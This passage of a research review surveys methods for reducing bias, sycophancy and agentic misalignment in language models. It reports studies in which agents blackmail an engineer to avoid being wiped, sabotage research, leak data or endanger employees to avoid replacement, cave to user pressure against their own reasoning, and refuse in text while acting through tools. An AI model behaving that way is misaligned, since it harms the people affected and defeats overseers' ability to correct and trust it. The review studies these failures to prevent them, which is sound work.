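An image generator can leave traces that people don't notice but a model can use. In *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough*, Hirota, Andrews and colleagues (2024) showed how ordinary augmentation can make these traces informative. They erased people from photographs and had a generator paint in a man or a woman, leaving the rest of the scene in place.

Suppose a data set has 2.3 photographs of men for every photograph of a woman. Adding one gender-swapped copy of each photograph balances the number of men and women, but 70% of the people in the edited copies are women, compared with 30% in the originals. A model can therefore use signs of editing as evidence that someone is a woman.

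To check for this, the researchers retouched a random body part in each test photograph without changing the person's gender. The table shows the ratio of men to women in the predictions of two image classifiers. The correct ratio was 2.3 in both versions of the test.

| Training data | ResNet-50, original photos | ResNet-50, retouched | Swin-T, original photos | Swin-T, retouched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
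| Real photos | 3.5 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| Real photos and swapped copies | 3.7 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| Painted-in people only | 1.9 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

Retouching just a hand or a head made the models trained on mixed data predict "woman" far more often. When every training picture contained a painted-in person, editing no longer distinguished men from women, and retouching barely changed the predictions.

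The all-generated data also worked best on real photographs. With the people hidden, a ResNet-50 trained on real photos guessed one gender from the surroundings 6.3 times as often as the other. The ratio was 4.6 after training on mixed data and 1.1 after training on painted-in people only, with almost no loss of accuracy in recognizing objects. This is stronger evidence of transfer to real photographs than the CLIP result, although it comes from models that label objects or write captions, not from chat models.

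The generator can also change more than the intended attribute. Hirota and colleagues made 30 versions of each picture for each gender and kept the one that best matched the caption and preserved the original objects and colors. Human raters judged the objects near the person to be similar to the original in 57% of the selected pictures, compared with 9% without this selection. The selected pictures still often differed from the originals in unintended ways, and some of those differences could reflect the generator's stereotypes.

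Newer image sets are designed to limit such differences. *Pinpoint Counterfactuals* (2024) edits only part of each picture and has produced more than 1.2 million image-caption pairs. On several measures of realism, its edited pictures scored slightly below real photographs, while fully generated pictures scored above them. A model could use a difference in either direction as a cue. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) keeps the original photograph and varies only the face. *Cultural Counterfactuals* (2026) regenerated samples of its pictures with different random seeds, though this wouldn't remove a trace that the generator leaves every time. The paper concluded that subtle artifacts were unlikely to explain the bias it had measured, but could not rule them out.

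### Converted voices

The equivalent for speech is voice conversion, which changes the apparent speaker but keeps the words. *CO-VADA* (2025) uses it to train programs that recognize emotion. It takes a recording that fits a biased pattern in the data, converts it to the voice of a speaker who doesn't fit the pattern, and keeps the original emotion label, just as a word swap keeps the original answer.

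Converted voices may not cover new speakers any better than word lists cover new words. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey, describes a case where converting training speech into other accents helped only with those accents. The mixing problem from images could also arise if a developer converts recordings mainly to add voices from one group, because a model may learn to associate the sound of conversion with that group. Neither source establishes whether training on converted voices makes a conversational speech model less biased on real recordings.

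Some corrections may belong in the connection between the encoder and the language model. The survey describes a speech translation system in which researchers trained only this connection, using recordings of Japanese dialects. This narrowed the gap in translation quality between the dialects and standard Japanese.

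## From single chat questions to long conversations and tool use

Most of the tests so far put one short question to a model and scored one answer, but people also use models for longer work. A recruiter may paste in a company's hiring policy along with a résumé, and a user may argue with a chatbot for half an hour. An agent, a model that acts through software tools, may read a company's email and send replies. The model should ignore the same details in all these settings, but much more text surrounds them, and its response may be an action.

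### Hiring tests with realistic detail

In simple hiring tests, an instruction not to discriminate is often enough to remove measurable bias. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether such instructions still work when the prompt looks more like a real hiring task. They took 111 real résumés, changed the names to signal the applicant's race and gender, and asked models whether to offer an interview. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions. For the realistic versions, they added a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

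With the simple prompts, four open models chose Black and white applicants for interviews at almost the same rates. Adding details about Meta raised Mistral Small 24B's difference from 2 to 11 percentage points. The same details produced differences of 6 to 9 points in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The bias disappeared when the commercial models reasoned before answering, but it returned when the prompt also asked for only the top 10%.

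The bias consistently favored Black applicants over white ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language from Meta's careers page caused it, but the bias was about as large after they deleted that language. The models' written reasoning didn't reveal the bias. For example, Claude 4 Sonnet reversed its decision on 63 résumés when the demographic signal changed, but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

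The counterfactual gap was close to zero in a short frame and large in a longer one that included company details, although the names and anti-bias instructions were the same.

Karvonen and Marks had more success with an edit to the model's activations. They built it from 116 templated scenarios, each about a paragraph long, that other researchers had generated with a language model. At each layer, they averaged the activations for each group and found the direction u, a vector of length 1, that separates the two averages. They also computed b, the midpoint between the groups along that direction. When the model reads a real application, the edit replaces each activation v with

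v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u,

where ⟨v, u⟩ is the component of v along u. After the edit, this component equals b for every applicant, so the direction no longer distinguishes the groups.

The edit reduced bias in the realistic prompts to below 2.5 points in all four open models, and usually to below 1 point. It also worked when a résumé signaled race through an alumni group at a historically Black college instead of a name, although the templates had used other signals. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

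In the earlier toy model, editing the model's internals is like directly setting the shared part of the gap to zero. But an edit can depend on the templates used to build it. Karvonen and Marks cite an earlier attempt on two smaller models that roughly halved racial bias but generalized poorly to other prompt templates. Karvonen and Marks did not fine-tune any models, so we don't know whether fine-tuning on the same 116 scenarios would have worked as well as their edit.

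### Five turns of disagreement

The sycophancy fix by Wei and colleagues was tested on single prompts, but a user who disagrees can keep arguing. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) introduces SYCON Bench, a set of 500 conversations with five user turns each, divided into three settings. In the debate setting, the model has to defend an assigned position while the user repeats the same sentence of disagreement. In the other two, the user's question assumes a stereotype or a false claim, and the follow-up messages use a fixed sequence of persuasive strategies. For example, the user might cite personal experience, then other people's, then a news article.

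Hong and colleagues measured how many turns a model lasted, on average, before it first departed from the expected position. The maximum is 5.

| Model | Debate | Stereotype | False fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.83 | 0.72 | 1.93 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 4.90 | 1.32 | 2.35 |
| GPT-4o | 4.67 | 1.23 | 2.92 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.47 | 2.73 | 2.92 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.85 | 2.72 | 3.21 |

Larger models were much better at defending an assigned position, but that did little to predict how they would handle a stereotype. GPT-4o held its position for nearly the whole debate but lasted only 1.23 turns when the question assumed a stereotype. Part of the difference is that the debate prompt gives the model a position to hold, while in the other settings the model has to detect the problem without being told. Lack of knowledge explains only some of the failures. When Hong and colleagues asked models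 directly whether the false facts they had accepted in their first answers were true, the models correctly rejected 51% to 75% of them.

*FIGS* (2026), a later benchmark, criticizes SYCON Bench for rewarding persistence alone. In SYCON Bench, as in most of the single-turn tests, the user never gives the model a good reason to change its answer.

### Twenty-five turns with an adaptive user

Five turns may also be too few. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had another language model play a confident but mistaken user for up to 25 turns. This simulated user reads each reply and writes a new one-sentence challenge, choosing from 24 tactics such as an appeal to common knowledge or to pity. A judge model scores each reply from 4 to 0 by how firmly it holds the correct position. A score of 0, called a collapse, means the model has asserted the false claim as a general truth in its own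 voice.

The test used 100 questions that assumed a false fact and 100 that assumed a stereotype. The table shows the percentage of conversations that had collapsed by a given turn.

| Model | False fact, turn 5 | False fact, turn 25 | Stereotype, turn 5 | Stereotype, turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 65 | 0 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 74 | 9 | 21 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 92 | 30 | 55 |
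| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 97 | 41 | 62 |

The figures for false facts include the 2% to 8% of questions on which the model missed the error in its first answer. GPT-5.6 Terra had no collapses over stereotypes by turn 5, but a fifth of its conversations had collapsed by turn 25, so a five-turn test would have given it a misleading perfect score.

The models often gave in while their reasoning still contained the right answer. In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that the sensors detect metal, but gave in at turn 12. In its reasoning at that point, the model described agreeing as a lie and planned to add a corrective note, but it left the note out of its reply. When a model gave in and its reasoning trace was visible, the trace still contained the correct position 50% to 89% of the time, depending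 on the model and the type of question. More factual training would probably not prevent these failures.

Tang and colleagues also measured how much the collapse rate depends on the simulated user. With the fixed scripts from SYCON Bench, DeepSeek V4 Pro collapsed on 20% of the false facts by turn 5. The rate rose to 33% when the simulated user could adapt its messages but had only the four strategies from those scripts, and to 50% when it had all 24 tactics. Templated pushback therefore underestimated the collapse rate by more than half, partly because the messages didn't respond to the model and partly because they covered too few kinds of pressure.

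Emotional appeals appeared to be the most effective tactic. The model's position weakened on 44% of turns with an emotional appeal, compared with 20% for appeals to logic and 22% for plain disagreement. However, the simulated user chose its own tactics and may have used emotional appeals when the model's position was already weakening.

All four models resisted stereotypes better than false facts. Tang and colleagues attribute this to training coverage, since developers train models not to endorse stereotypes but don't train them to defend a fact against a persistent user. This is plausible, but they did not test it. Their definition of collapse also makes the stereotype figures look better. When one model advised a traveler to act as if everyone in a country were out to get them, the judge didn't count this as a collapse because the reply never stated the stereotype as a fact. Claude Sonnet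 5 both played the user and judged the replies, including its own, although its verdicts agreed with a human's on 88% of 100 sampled turns.

A model can also be resistant because it doesn't engage at all. The base version of Olmo 3 7B, which has had no chat training, collapsed on only 8% of the stereotype questions, the lowest rate of any model in the study. It often repeated the same reply, much like the classifiers in the earlier section that passed invariance tests by giving a constant answer.

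### Bias that depends on earlier turns

A user can also split a biased question across several turns, none of which looks biased alone. *FairMT-Bench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests this with about 10,000 five-turn dialogues. In one type, the user mentions Muslims early on and later asks whether "they" are more likely to be terrorists. In another, the user has the model paraphrase biased statements and then asks it a question that draws on them.

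The models failed on different types of dialogue. In dialogues based on a hate speech data set, Llama 2 7B gave biased answers in 44% of those that used pronouns, but in under 1% of those where the user had planted biased statements earlier. Fan and colleagues think the Llama 2 models rely heavily on keywords to detect bias. If so, their safety training has the same limitation as a list of identity terms, which misses groups referred to only by pronouns.

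They isolated the effect of the conversation by giving each model only the final message of every dialogue and comparing its answers with those it gave after the full dialogue. Five of the six models were more biased with the earlier turns than without them, typically by 5 to 10 percentage points on stereotypes and about 10 on hateful material. Gemma 7B was the exception, mainly because its bias fell sharply in dialogues that first established a fixed answer format with harmless questions.

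This comparison doesn't test invariance alone. A question about "them" has no target when it stands alone, so the earlier turns supply some of the biased content as well as the context. Bias also rose from turn to turn within the dialogues, but the messages became more pointed towards the end. The models were from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may keep track of pronouns better. The safest conclusion is that passing a single-question test doesn't show that a model can recognize the same bias spread over several messages.

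### Training models to withstand pressure

A few studies have trained models for this kind of pressure, and one tried to preserve the ability to change an answer for a good reason. Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, define two conditions. Let π(P, C, Q) be the model's distribution of answers to question Q, given pressure P from the user and evidence C. The answers should not depend on the pressure:

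π(P, C, Q) = π(∅, C, Q),

where ∅ means no pressure. They should still depend on the evidence, so that if C′ supports the opposite conclusion,

π(P, C, Q) ≠ π(P, C′, Q).

A model that never changes its mind meets the first condition and fails the second.

The training data had 800 groups of prompts on mathematics, physics, and matters of opinion such as politics. Each group combined a question with two opposing pieces of evidence and templated claims of authority at three strengths, such as a statement that the user is an expert. The user always asserted the same opinion, so agreeing was right with one piece of evidence and wrong with the other. The single-turn sycophancy templates lacked this kind of contrast. The researchers first fine-tuned each model on answers to prompts without pressure, then used reinforcement learning with separate rewards for resisting pressure and following the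 evidence.

The first stage, fine-tuning on prompts without pressure, made Llama 3.1 8B worse at resisting pressure. On factual questions with the strongest pressure, the model kept its position 95% of the time before training, 81% after this first stage, and 97% after reinforcement learning. Training on good answers to ordinary questions was therefore not enough, and the model needed examples that included pressure.

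Mohsin and colleagues then tested five models on forms of pressure that were absent from training. When a prompt suggested a wrong answer, the rate of sycophantic answers fell by about 16 points, from 69–80% to 53–64%, but the models still followed the suggestion more than half the time. The rate at which they gave in to "Are you sure?" fell by at most 4 points, but it was initially no higher than 6%, so this result is only weak evidence about longer arguments.

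Training did not help when the user was emotionally invested in an opinion, or with two kinds of sycophancy that the model can avoid only by challenging a question's premise. These cases resemble the hardest ones in the 25-turn test, which combined false premises with emotional appeals. Learning to resist claims of authority seems to have had little effect on how the model handles these other kinds of pressure.

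Other researchers train on conversations directly. *Sycophancy under Pressure* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on adversarial dialogues made models of several families and sizes more resistant to sycophancy on science exam questions, while their accuracy stayed similar.

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) presents a method that does not need correct answers. The method samples a group of answers to the same question from the model, and each answer includes a prediction of how the whole group will respond. One part of the reward is higher for answers that are more common than the group predicted. If 60% of the group answers "true" and the average prediction was 40%, an answer of "true" receives log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The other part rewards accurate predictions.

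On true-or-false questions, the share of answers that flipped under pressure fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. These results were comparable to those from the labeled synthetic data of Wei and colleagues, but the method took much more computing power. Mytsyk and colleagues also trained on conversations from SYCON Bench, split into a separate example for each turn. This trains the model to reply at a given point, but doesn't reward it for how the whole conversation turns out. No one appears to have trained a model on short conversations and then tested it on 25 turns with an adaptive user.

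### When the answer is an action

Safety training in chat mostly shapes what a model writes, but an agent can also take actions. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) found that all six models they tested sometimes refused a request in writing while using a tool to carry it out. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports the same behavior and attributes it to training that targets the model's text but doesn't directly govern its tool use.

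The most detailed study of how to close this gap is *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. It used fictional scenarios called honeypots, in which an agent can reach its goal by doing something clearly wrong. In one, the agent's goal is to serve American interests. It learns from emails that a man named Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. Other scenarios give the agent a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Models from several companies, including Claude 4 models, had sometimes chosen blackmail in earlier tests.

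Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations: alignment training might have accidentally rewarded such behavior, training for other skills might have generalized badly, or alignment training might not have covered these situations, so the model fell back on habits from pretraining. They concluded that the third was largely right. Nearly all of Claude 4's alignment data was ordinary chat without tools. A honeypot prompt reads like the start of a dramatic story, and the model may continue it the way science fiction about AI often goes.

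On a test of research sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the prompt gave the agent a randomly chosen name instead of "Claude". The name should make no difference to whether an agent sabotages research, so some of the model's good behavior was apparently tied to the character it had learned to play in chat. Misbehavior also fell during reinforcement learning, even in a model without any of the new training, which is further evidence against the first two explanations.

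### Near-copies of the test

Kutasov and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, which was to train on scenarios like the test. They had Claude write tens of thousands of these scenarios and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the agent didn't misbehave. The table shows how often the models misbehaved, averaged over the three types of honeypot.

| Training data | Tokens | Misbehavior |
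|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Near-copies, good behavior only | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| Near-copies, with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The first set of near-copies had a surprisingly small effect, and the responses seem to have been the problem. The model had produced them itself, and the filter checked only that the model had behaved well. In many of them, the agent paid little attention to the unethical option. Narrow coverage can't explain the small effect, because the training scenarios closely resembled the test.

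The researchers got better responses by adding instructions to the prompt, such as to oppose deception and to leave important decisions to people. They recorded the responses and removed the instructions before training. This resembles consistency training, except that the extra text in the prompt improves the answer instead of distorting it. The agent still turned down the same opportunities, but it now explained why they were wrong and looked for legitimate ways to raise its concerns. Misbehavior fell to about 3%.

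The advice data is much less like the test. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight. The model only gives advice and has no tools. In one example, the security architect of a power grid asks whether automated defenses should be able to affect more of the network without human approval. Three million tokens of this data worked as well as 85 million tokens of the best near-copies.

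The model trained on advice also had the lowest overall rate of misaligned behavior in a broader automated audit. A similar difference appeared in released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on near-copies, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. Training on near-copies can therefore hide a problem by lowering the score on the test that would have detected it.

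The advice data is less like the test than the near-copies are, but that may not be the only reason it generalizes better. A second copy of Claude also rewrote every response in the advice data to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should think and behave. Without this step, the misbehavior rate was 19%, higher than with even the first set of near-copies. Skipping an earlier step that improved the users' questions raised the rate only to 2%, within the margin of error. Kutasov and colleagues don't report a version of the near-copies with the same rewriting, so the quality of the responses may account for much of the advantage in efficiency. Still, training on advice in a chat clearly changed how the model behaved as an agent, which training on ordinary chat data had failed to do.

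### Stories and documents about good behavior

If the model was falling back on what it had learned in pretraining, changing that should also help. Kutasov and colleagues tested this with synthetic document training, which the next section covers. They trained a base model on generated text, then gave it a small amount of ordinary chat training so that it could answer questions.

Training on 14 million tokens of fictional stories about AIs that follow the constitution significantly reduced misbehavior on the honeypots, although the stories weren't about blackmail or similar situations. A larger collection that combined stories with articles, podcast transcripts and other documents about the constitution reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The starting rate is higher than in the table above because these models had only light chat training and the test covers blackmail alone. The blackmail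 rate was still falling as the researchers expanded the collection to 350 million tokens.

Another set of about 12,000 stories showed characters handling difficult conversations calmly, setting boundaries and coping with self-criticism. Adding it to the other documents lowered misbehavior by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues aren't sure whether the psychological content mattered or whether any stories about kind, ethical AIs would have worked equally well.

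Models that could recall more of the constitution also tended to blackmail less, so they had not merely memorized the text. But they still described their values differently when asked what "Claude" thinks than when asked what "you" think. This difference persisted after further training on good chat responses, and even Claude Opus 4.5 showed it.

### Reinforcement learning and unused tools

Developers usually finish training with reinforcement learning, which could undo an earlier correction. To check, Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a small Claude model. One had only ordinary fine-tuning. The other three trained first on documents about the constitution, then on ordinary data, high-quality harmlessness data, or high-quality answers about the model's values. All four then went through the same reinforcement learning. The documents and better chat data improved results on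 the constitution tests and a short version of the automated audit, and the advantage lasted throughout reinforcement learning.

This is encouraging, but the reinforcement learning tasks were also about avoiding harm, so they pushed the model in the same direction as the earlier training. Tasks that reward only finished code or a completed sale would be a harder test. Claude Opus 4.5 went through full production training and scored 0% on the agentic misalignment tests, but Anthropic had also made many other changes to its training.

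The last experiment is the closest to ordinary data augmentation. The researchers took chat tasks in which a user makes a harmful request and left the request unchanged. They added definitions of tools that were never useful for the task, and made the system prompts (the developer's instructions at the start of a conversation) longer and more varied. The right response was still to avoid helping with the harm. Mixing in these altered tasks made misbehavior on the honeypots fall faster during training, a small but significant improvement. The model never had to use a tool, so having tools in the prompt may have been enough to weaken the link between good behavior and plain chat. Because the tools and system prompts changed together, the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

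Kutasov and colleagues caution that their honeypots cover only a few situations, so a score of zero doesn't rule out harmful actions elsewhere. Most of the experiments used small and medium-sized Claude models, and other companies may get different results with their own models and training methods. The researchers also don't expect this training to protect a model from reinforcement learning tasks that reward cheating.

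Other researchers train on tool use itself. According to *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), AgentAlign combines refusals of harmful tasks with multi-step examples of harmless ones, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse whenever it has tools. Another method trains agents to ask the user for confirmation before sensitive actions. These methods mostly use tools with named functions and clearly defined inputs. An agent that clicks and types on a screen has no such labels to show which actions are dangerous, so it may need its own training examples.

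## Teaching the reasons for a behaviour through synthetic documents

Demonstrations show a model what to do, but they usually fit more than one rule, as in the earlier example of the ten names. Some researchers try to settle which rule the model learns by first training it, before any demonstrations, on generated articles, memos and reports that describe the intended rule and the reasons for it. If this worked well enough, a developer could write one good explanation instead of demonstrating the rule in every frame, language and situation.

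In the earlier toy model, training ends at the solution nearest to the starting point, and documents might move that point. If they cut the shared part of the gap from 1 to 0.5, training on three frames leaves a gap of 0.125 in an unseen frame. Without the documents, getting the gap that small would take seven frames. Researchers who tried this on real models in 2026 got conflicting results about how much the documents help and whether the effect survives later training.

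### Model spec midtraining

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, proposed a method with four steps:

1. Write a specification, or Model Spec, that describes how the model should behave and why.
2. Generate a large and varied collection of documents that discuss the specification.
3. Train the model on these documents after pretraining and before alignment fine-tuning, a stage known as midtraining. The model learns to predict the next word, as in pretraining.
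4. Fine-tune the model on sample conversations in which an assistant follows the specification.

The documents are meant to teach the model the principles, and the conversations are meant to teach it to act on them. Developers usually split the specification into separate points and generate many documents about each, as Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) explain in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, the most critical study of the approach so far.

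### The cheese experiment

Suppose a developer wants a model to favor things that most people can afford, but has only chat transcripts about cheese, in which the assistant says, for example, that it prefers cream cheese to Brie. Such preferences fit a liking for affordable things, but they also fit a liking for American things or no wider value at all.

Li and colleagues wrote two specifications that explained the cheese preferences, one by affordability and the other by American values. They trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about each, then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese transcripts. The affordability copy then preferred cheaper options in art, transportation and fashion. The other copy took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies trained on the documents and general chat data, but not on the cheese transcripts, showed the values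 less strongly.

The cheese data was identical, so the difference must come from the documents, but they could have produced it in two ways. They might have told the model how to interpret the cheese data, as intended. Or they might have made the model more pro-American whatever came next. Baines and colleagues tried to separate these effects by repeating the experiment on six models and computing

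[T(documents, cheese) − T(no documents, cheese)] − [T(documents, no cheese) − T(no documents, no cheese)],

where T is how strongly the model shows the value. The result is positive if the documents have more effect when the cheese data follows them. An asterisk marks results whose 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

| Model | Affordability | Pro-American values |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.04 | 0.16* |
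| Gemma | 0.12* | 0.04* |
| OLMo | −0.01 | 0.09* |
| Qwen | −0.03 | 0.02 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.20* | 0.01 |
| Granite | 0.08* | 0.06* |

Only Gemma and Granite showed the intended effect for both values, and one of Gemma's results is marginal. In OLMo, Qwen and Nemo, the pro-American documents produced stronger pro-American views without the cheese data than with it. Baines and colleagues trained each version once and lacked some of the original data and scoring code, so the individual numbers are uncertain. Still, documents seem to steer the interpretation of ambiguous examples only weakly, and only in some models.

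### Fewer demonstrations

Li and colleagues got much larger effects in a more realistic test. The model handles a company's email, discovers that it may be replaced, and could prevent this by leaking data or putting an employee in danger. Their specification explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgment, and why a model with limited knowledge shouldn't reason that the end justifies the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning conversations were single-turn. The table shows how often the models took a harmful action.

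| Training | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| No new training | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

The documents alone did much worse than the combination. But documents followed by conversations without written reasoning did better than conversations with written reasoning and no documents.

To test how many conversations the documents could replace, the researchers fixed the documents at 41 million tokens and varied the number of conversations from 1,250 to 80,000. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about a fortieth as much conversation data for similar results. Qwen3 needed about a sixtieth as much when the conversations had no written reasoning and a tenth as much when they did. These fractions don't count the documents themselves. The documents also helped less as the number of conversations grew. With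 the largest set of conversations that included reasoning, Qwen3 almost never misbehaved, with or without the documents.

The specification and the test were both largely about self-preservation, so the result shows transfer from chat to tool use within one subject. That is still impressive, since ordinary chat data had not produced the same transfer in Anthropic's experiments.

### Rules that no demonstration covers

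The proposal would be most useful for behavior that the demonstrations leave out entirely. Baines and colleagues tested this in an invented world where AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. A document called the Charter has seven clauses that can determine which crew is chosen. One requires a crew's skill to match the difficulty of the voyage, and another gives priority to crews with fewer voyages that year. The generated documents covered all seven clauses. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 assignments in which only five of the clauses affected the choice.

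After this training, the models followed the five demonstrated clauses almost perfectly, whether or not they had seen the documents. On the other two clauses, GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 110 billion parameters, chose the right crew 53% of the time if it had trained on the documents and 19% if it had trained on unrelated text. For Gemma 3 27B, the rates were 37% and 26%.

A second experiment used documents to teach models about "Python 4", a fictional programming language with eight unusual rules, then fine-tuned them on examples that demonstrated four of the rules. The fine-tuning undid some of what the documents had taught. GLM used the other four rules in 75% of test problems before fine-tuning and 50% after 1,024 examples. Gemma 4 12B's rate fell from 48% to 9%. Perhaps the models learned from the examples that Python 4 code looks much like ordinary Python apart from the four demonstrated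 rules.

These rules are mostly arbitrary conventions. Nobody could work out from the purpose of Python 4 that "AND" must be in capitals, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether a model can derive good behavior from a good reason. But they show that a model may fail to apply a rule after training on millions of words about it.

### A few contrary examples

The clerks could also have a simpler motive, which is to maximize profit by choosing the cheapest crew. In their main experiment, Baines and colleagues trained models on documents about clerks who follow the Charter or clerks who maximize profit, then fine-tuned them on assignments where both motives lead to the same crew. They then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with assignments where the motives conflict and the clerk chooses the cheapest crew. The table shows how often GLM followed the Charter in new conflicts.

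| Documents | Ambiguous examples only | 2% of examples favor profit |
|---|---|---|
| Charter, 190 million tokens | 90% | 13% |
| Charter, 1 billion tokens | 89% | 17% |
| Unrelated text | 37% | 5% |

The documents worked very well with ambiguous examples, but 164 contrary examples removed nearly all of their effect. Using five times as much text hardly helped. In the opposite test, GLM trained on the profit documents chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time, but 46% of the time when 2% of the examples favored the Charter.

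The contrary examples were stronger than the figure of 2% suggests, because the other 98% fit both motives. Every example that distinguished the motives therefore favoured the same one. The toy model behaves similarly. Suppose documents have already reduced the shared gap to zero, and training then includes M frames that require a gap of 1, while all other frames are compatible with any gap. The nearest solution has a gap of M/(M + 1) in an unseen frame, or 0.9 for nine frames.

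Baines and colleagues got milder results when they repeated the email-agent experiment with some of the good conversations replaced by bad ones. With 2% replaced, the document-trained Qwen2.5 misbehaved 31% of the time, up from 6%, while a version without the documents misbehaved 65% of the time. With 20% replaced, the document-trained model returned to its original rate of 67%. Qwen3 returned to its original rate only with 80% replaced. The documents may have given more protection here because the remaining good conversations demonstrated the specification and so counteracted the bad ones.

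Interviewing the model would not have exposed the problem in the trading world. With or without the contrary examples, the Charter-trained GLM answered questions about the clauses equally well, and its answers were about equally likely to favour following rules over making a profit.

The training method also mattered. The researchers added the effects of the Charter documents to a chat version of Gemma 4 and trained it on the ambiguous assignments with reinforcement learning instead of supervised fine-tuning. Without written reasoning, the model followed the Charter only 8 points more often than a model without the documents, and both mostly chose the cheapest crew. With written reasoning, the model sometimes quoted the Charter word for word but still chose the cheapest crew.

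### Stories about well-behaved AIs

Documents can also depict good behaviour in stories and reports, without a specification. For *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) wrote 4,174 questions in which an AI must choose between an aligned action and a tempting misaligned one. For 2,671 of these, they generated documents in which an AI faces a similar choice, takes the aligned action and has reasons for rejecting the alternative. The documents included news articles, lecture transcripts and science fiction.

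The researchers pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, and these documents made up about 1% of the text. The rate of misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9% on the questions the documents were based on, and from 40% to 6% on the other questions. After identical chat and safety training, and with a prompt to be helpful, harmless and honest, the rate on the first set of questions was 34% without the documents and 9% with them. These effects are large, but the questions without matching documents still resembled the rest in subject and format.

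OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, tested the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. One version trained on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) about AIs that behave well. A second trained on the same number of documents about AIs that behave badly, and a third skipped this stage. All three then went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

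On the multiple-choice questions, the three versions ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on questions without matching documents. In seven chat tests, the models trained on documents about good and bad AIs scored about the same, except that the good-AI model was less likely to blackmail someone and the bad-AI model did better on a test of concern for human well-being. Both scored at least as well as the version trained without documents. In tests with tools, which included secret rule-breaking and cheating on impossible coding tasks, the three versions' average scores did not differ significantly.

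OpenAI concludes that the effects tend to disappear after reasoning training, although a small difference on the multiple-choice questions remained. Oddly, stories about bad AIs helped about as much as stories about good ones. The researchers raise the possibility that both make alignment more salient, so that the model picks up good behavior faster during reinforcement learning. If so, the benefit came from the documents' subject rather than their lesson.

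### Traits in Gemini 3 Flash

In June 2026, Google DeepMind reported trying to give Gemini 3 Flash a short list of good traits. The researchers generated Reddit threads, blog posts, emails and research papers about a world in which Gemini has these traits. For the chat data, they put the relevant trait in a larger model's instructions and had it answer requests for difficult advice, then critique and rewrite its answers. They removed these instructions before training.

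They chose four tests that differed from this data. In one, Gemini plays a therapist whose simulated client has escalating delusions. In another, an auditing model spends five turns trying to make Gemini violate a trait, adjusting its approach as it goes. The other two involve tools and pressure Gemini to meet a target or to protect itself from a threat to its autonomy.

The chat data improved results on all four tests, though sometimes only mildly. The documents improved results on most of the tests and often added to the benefit of the chat data, with little loss of general ability. But the researchers spent many weeks getting documents to work at all. Their early models lost skills and, like the trading clerks, learned the content of the documents without learning to act on it. They could list the traits when asked about good principles for an AI, but didn't reliably show them in conversation.

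Google DeepMind attributes the later success to several changes. The researchers planned which trait each document would show, how it would appear and why the action reflected it. They had a model rewrite every draft and began from a pretrained model instead of a chat model. Their best description of the traits also explained how to weigh them against each other and when not to follow them. Without such limits, a model can learn to show a trait everywhere. In one early version, the chat data contained so many reasonable requests for clarification that the model asked the user to clarify "What is 1+1?" The researchers did not test the changes separately, so it isn't clear which ones mattered.

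### Why the results differ

| Study | Documents | Later training | Result on the more distant tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | A specification and its reasons | Conversations that follow it | Large improvement |
| OpenAI | Stories and reports about good or bad AIs | Mathematics, coding and reasoning | No consistent difference |
| Baines and colleagues | Rules and motives in invented settings | Examples that cover some rules or fit two motives | Partial, and easily reversed |
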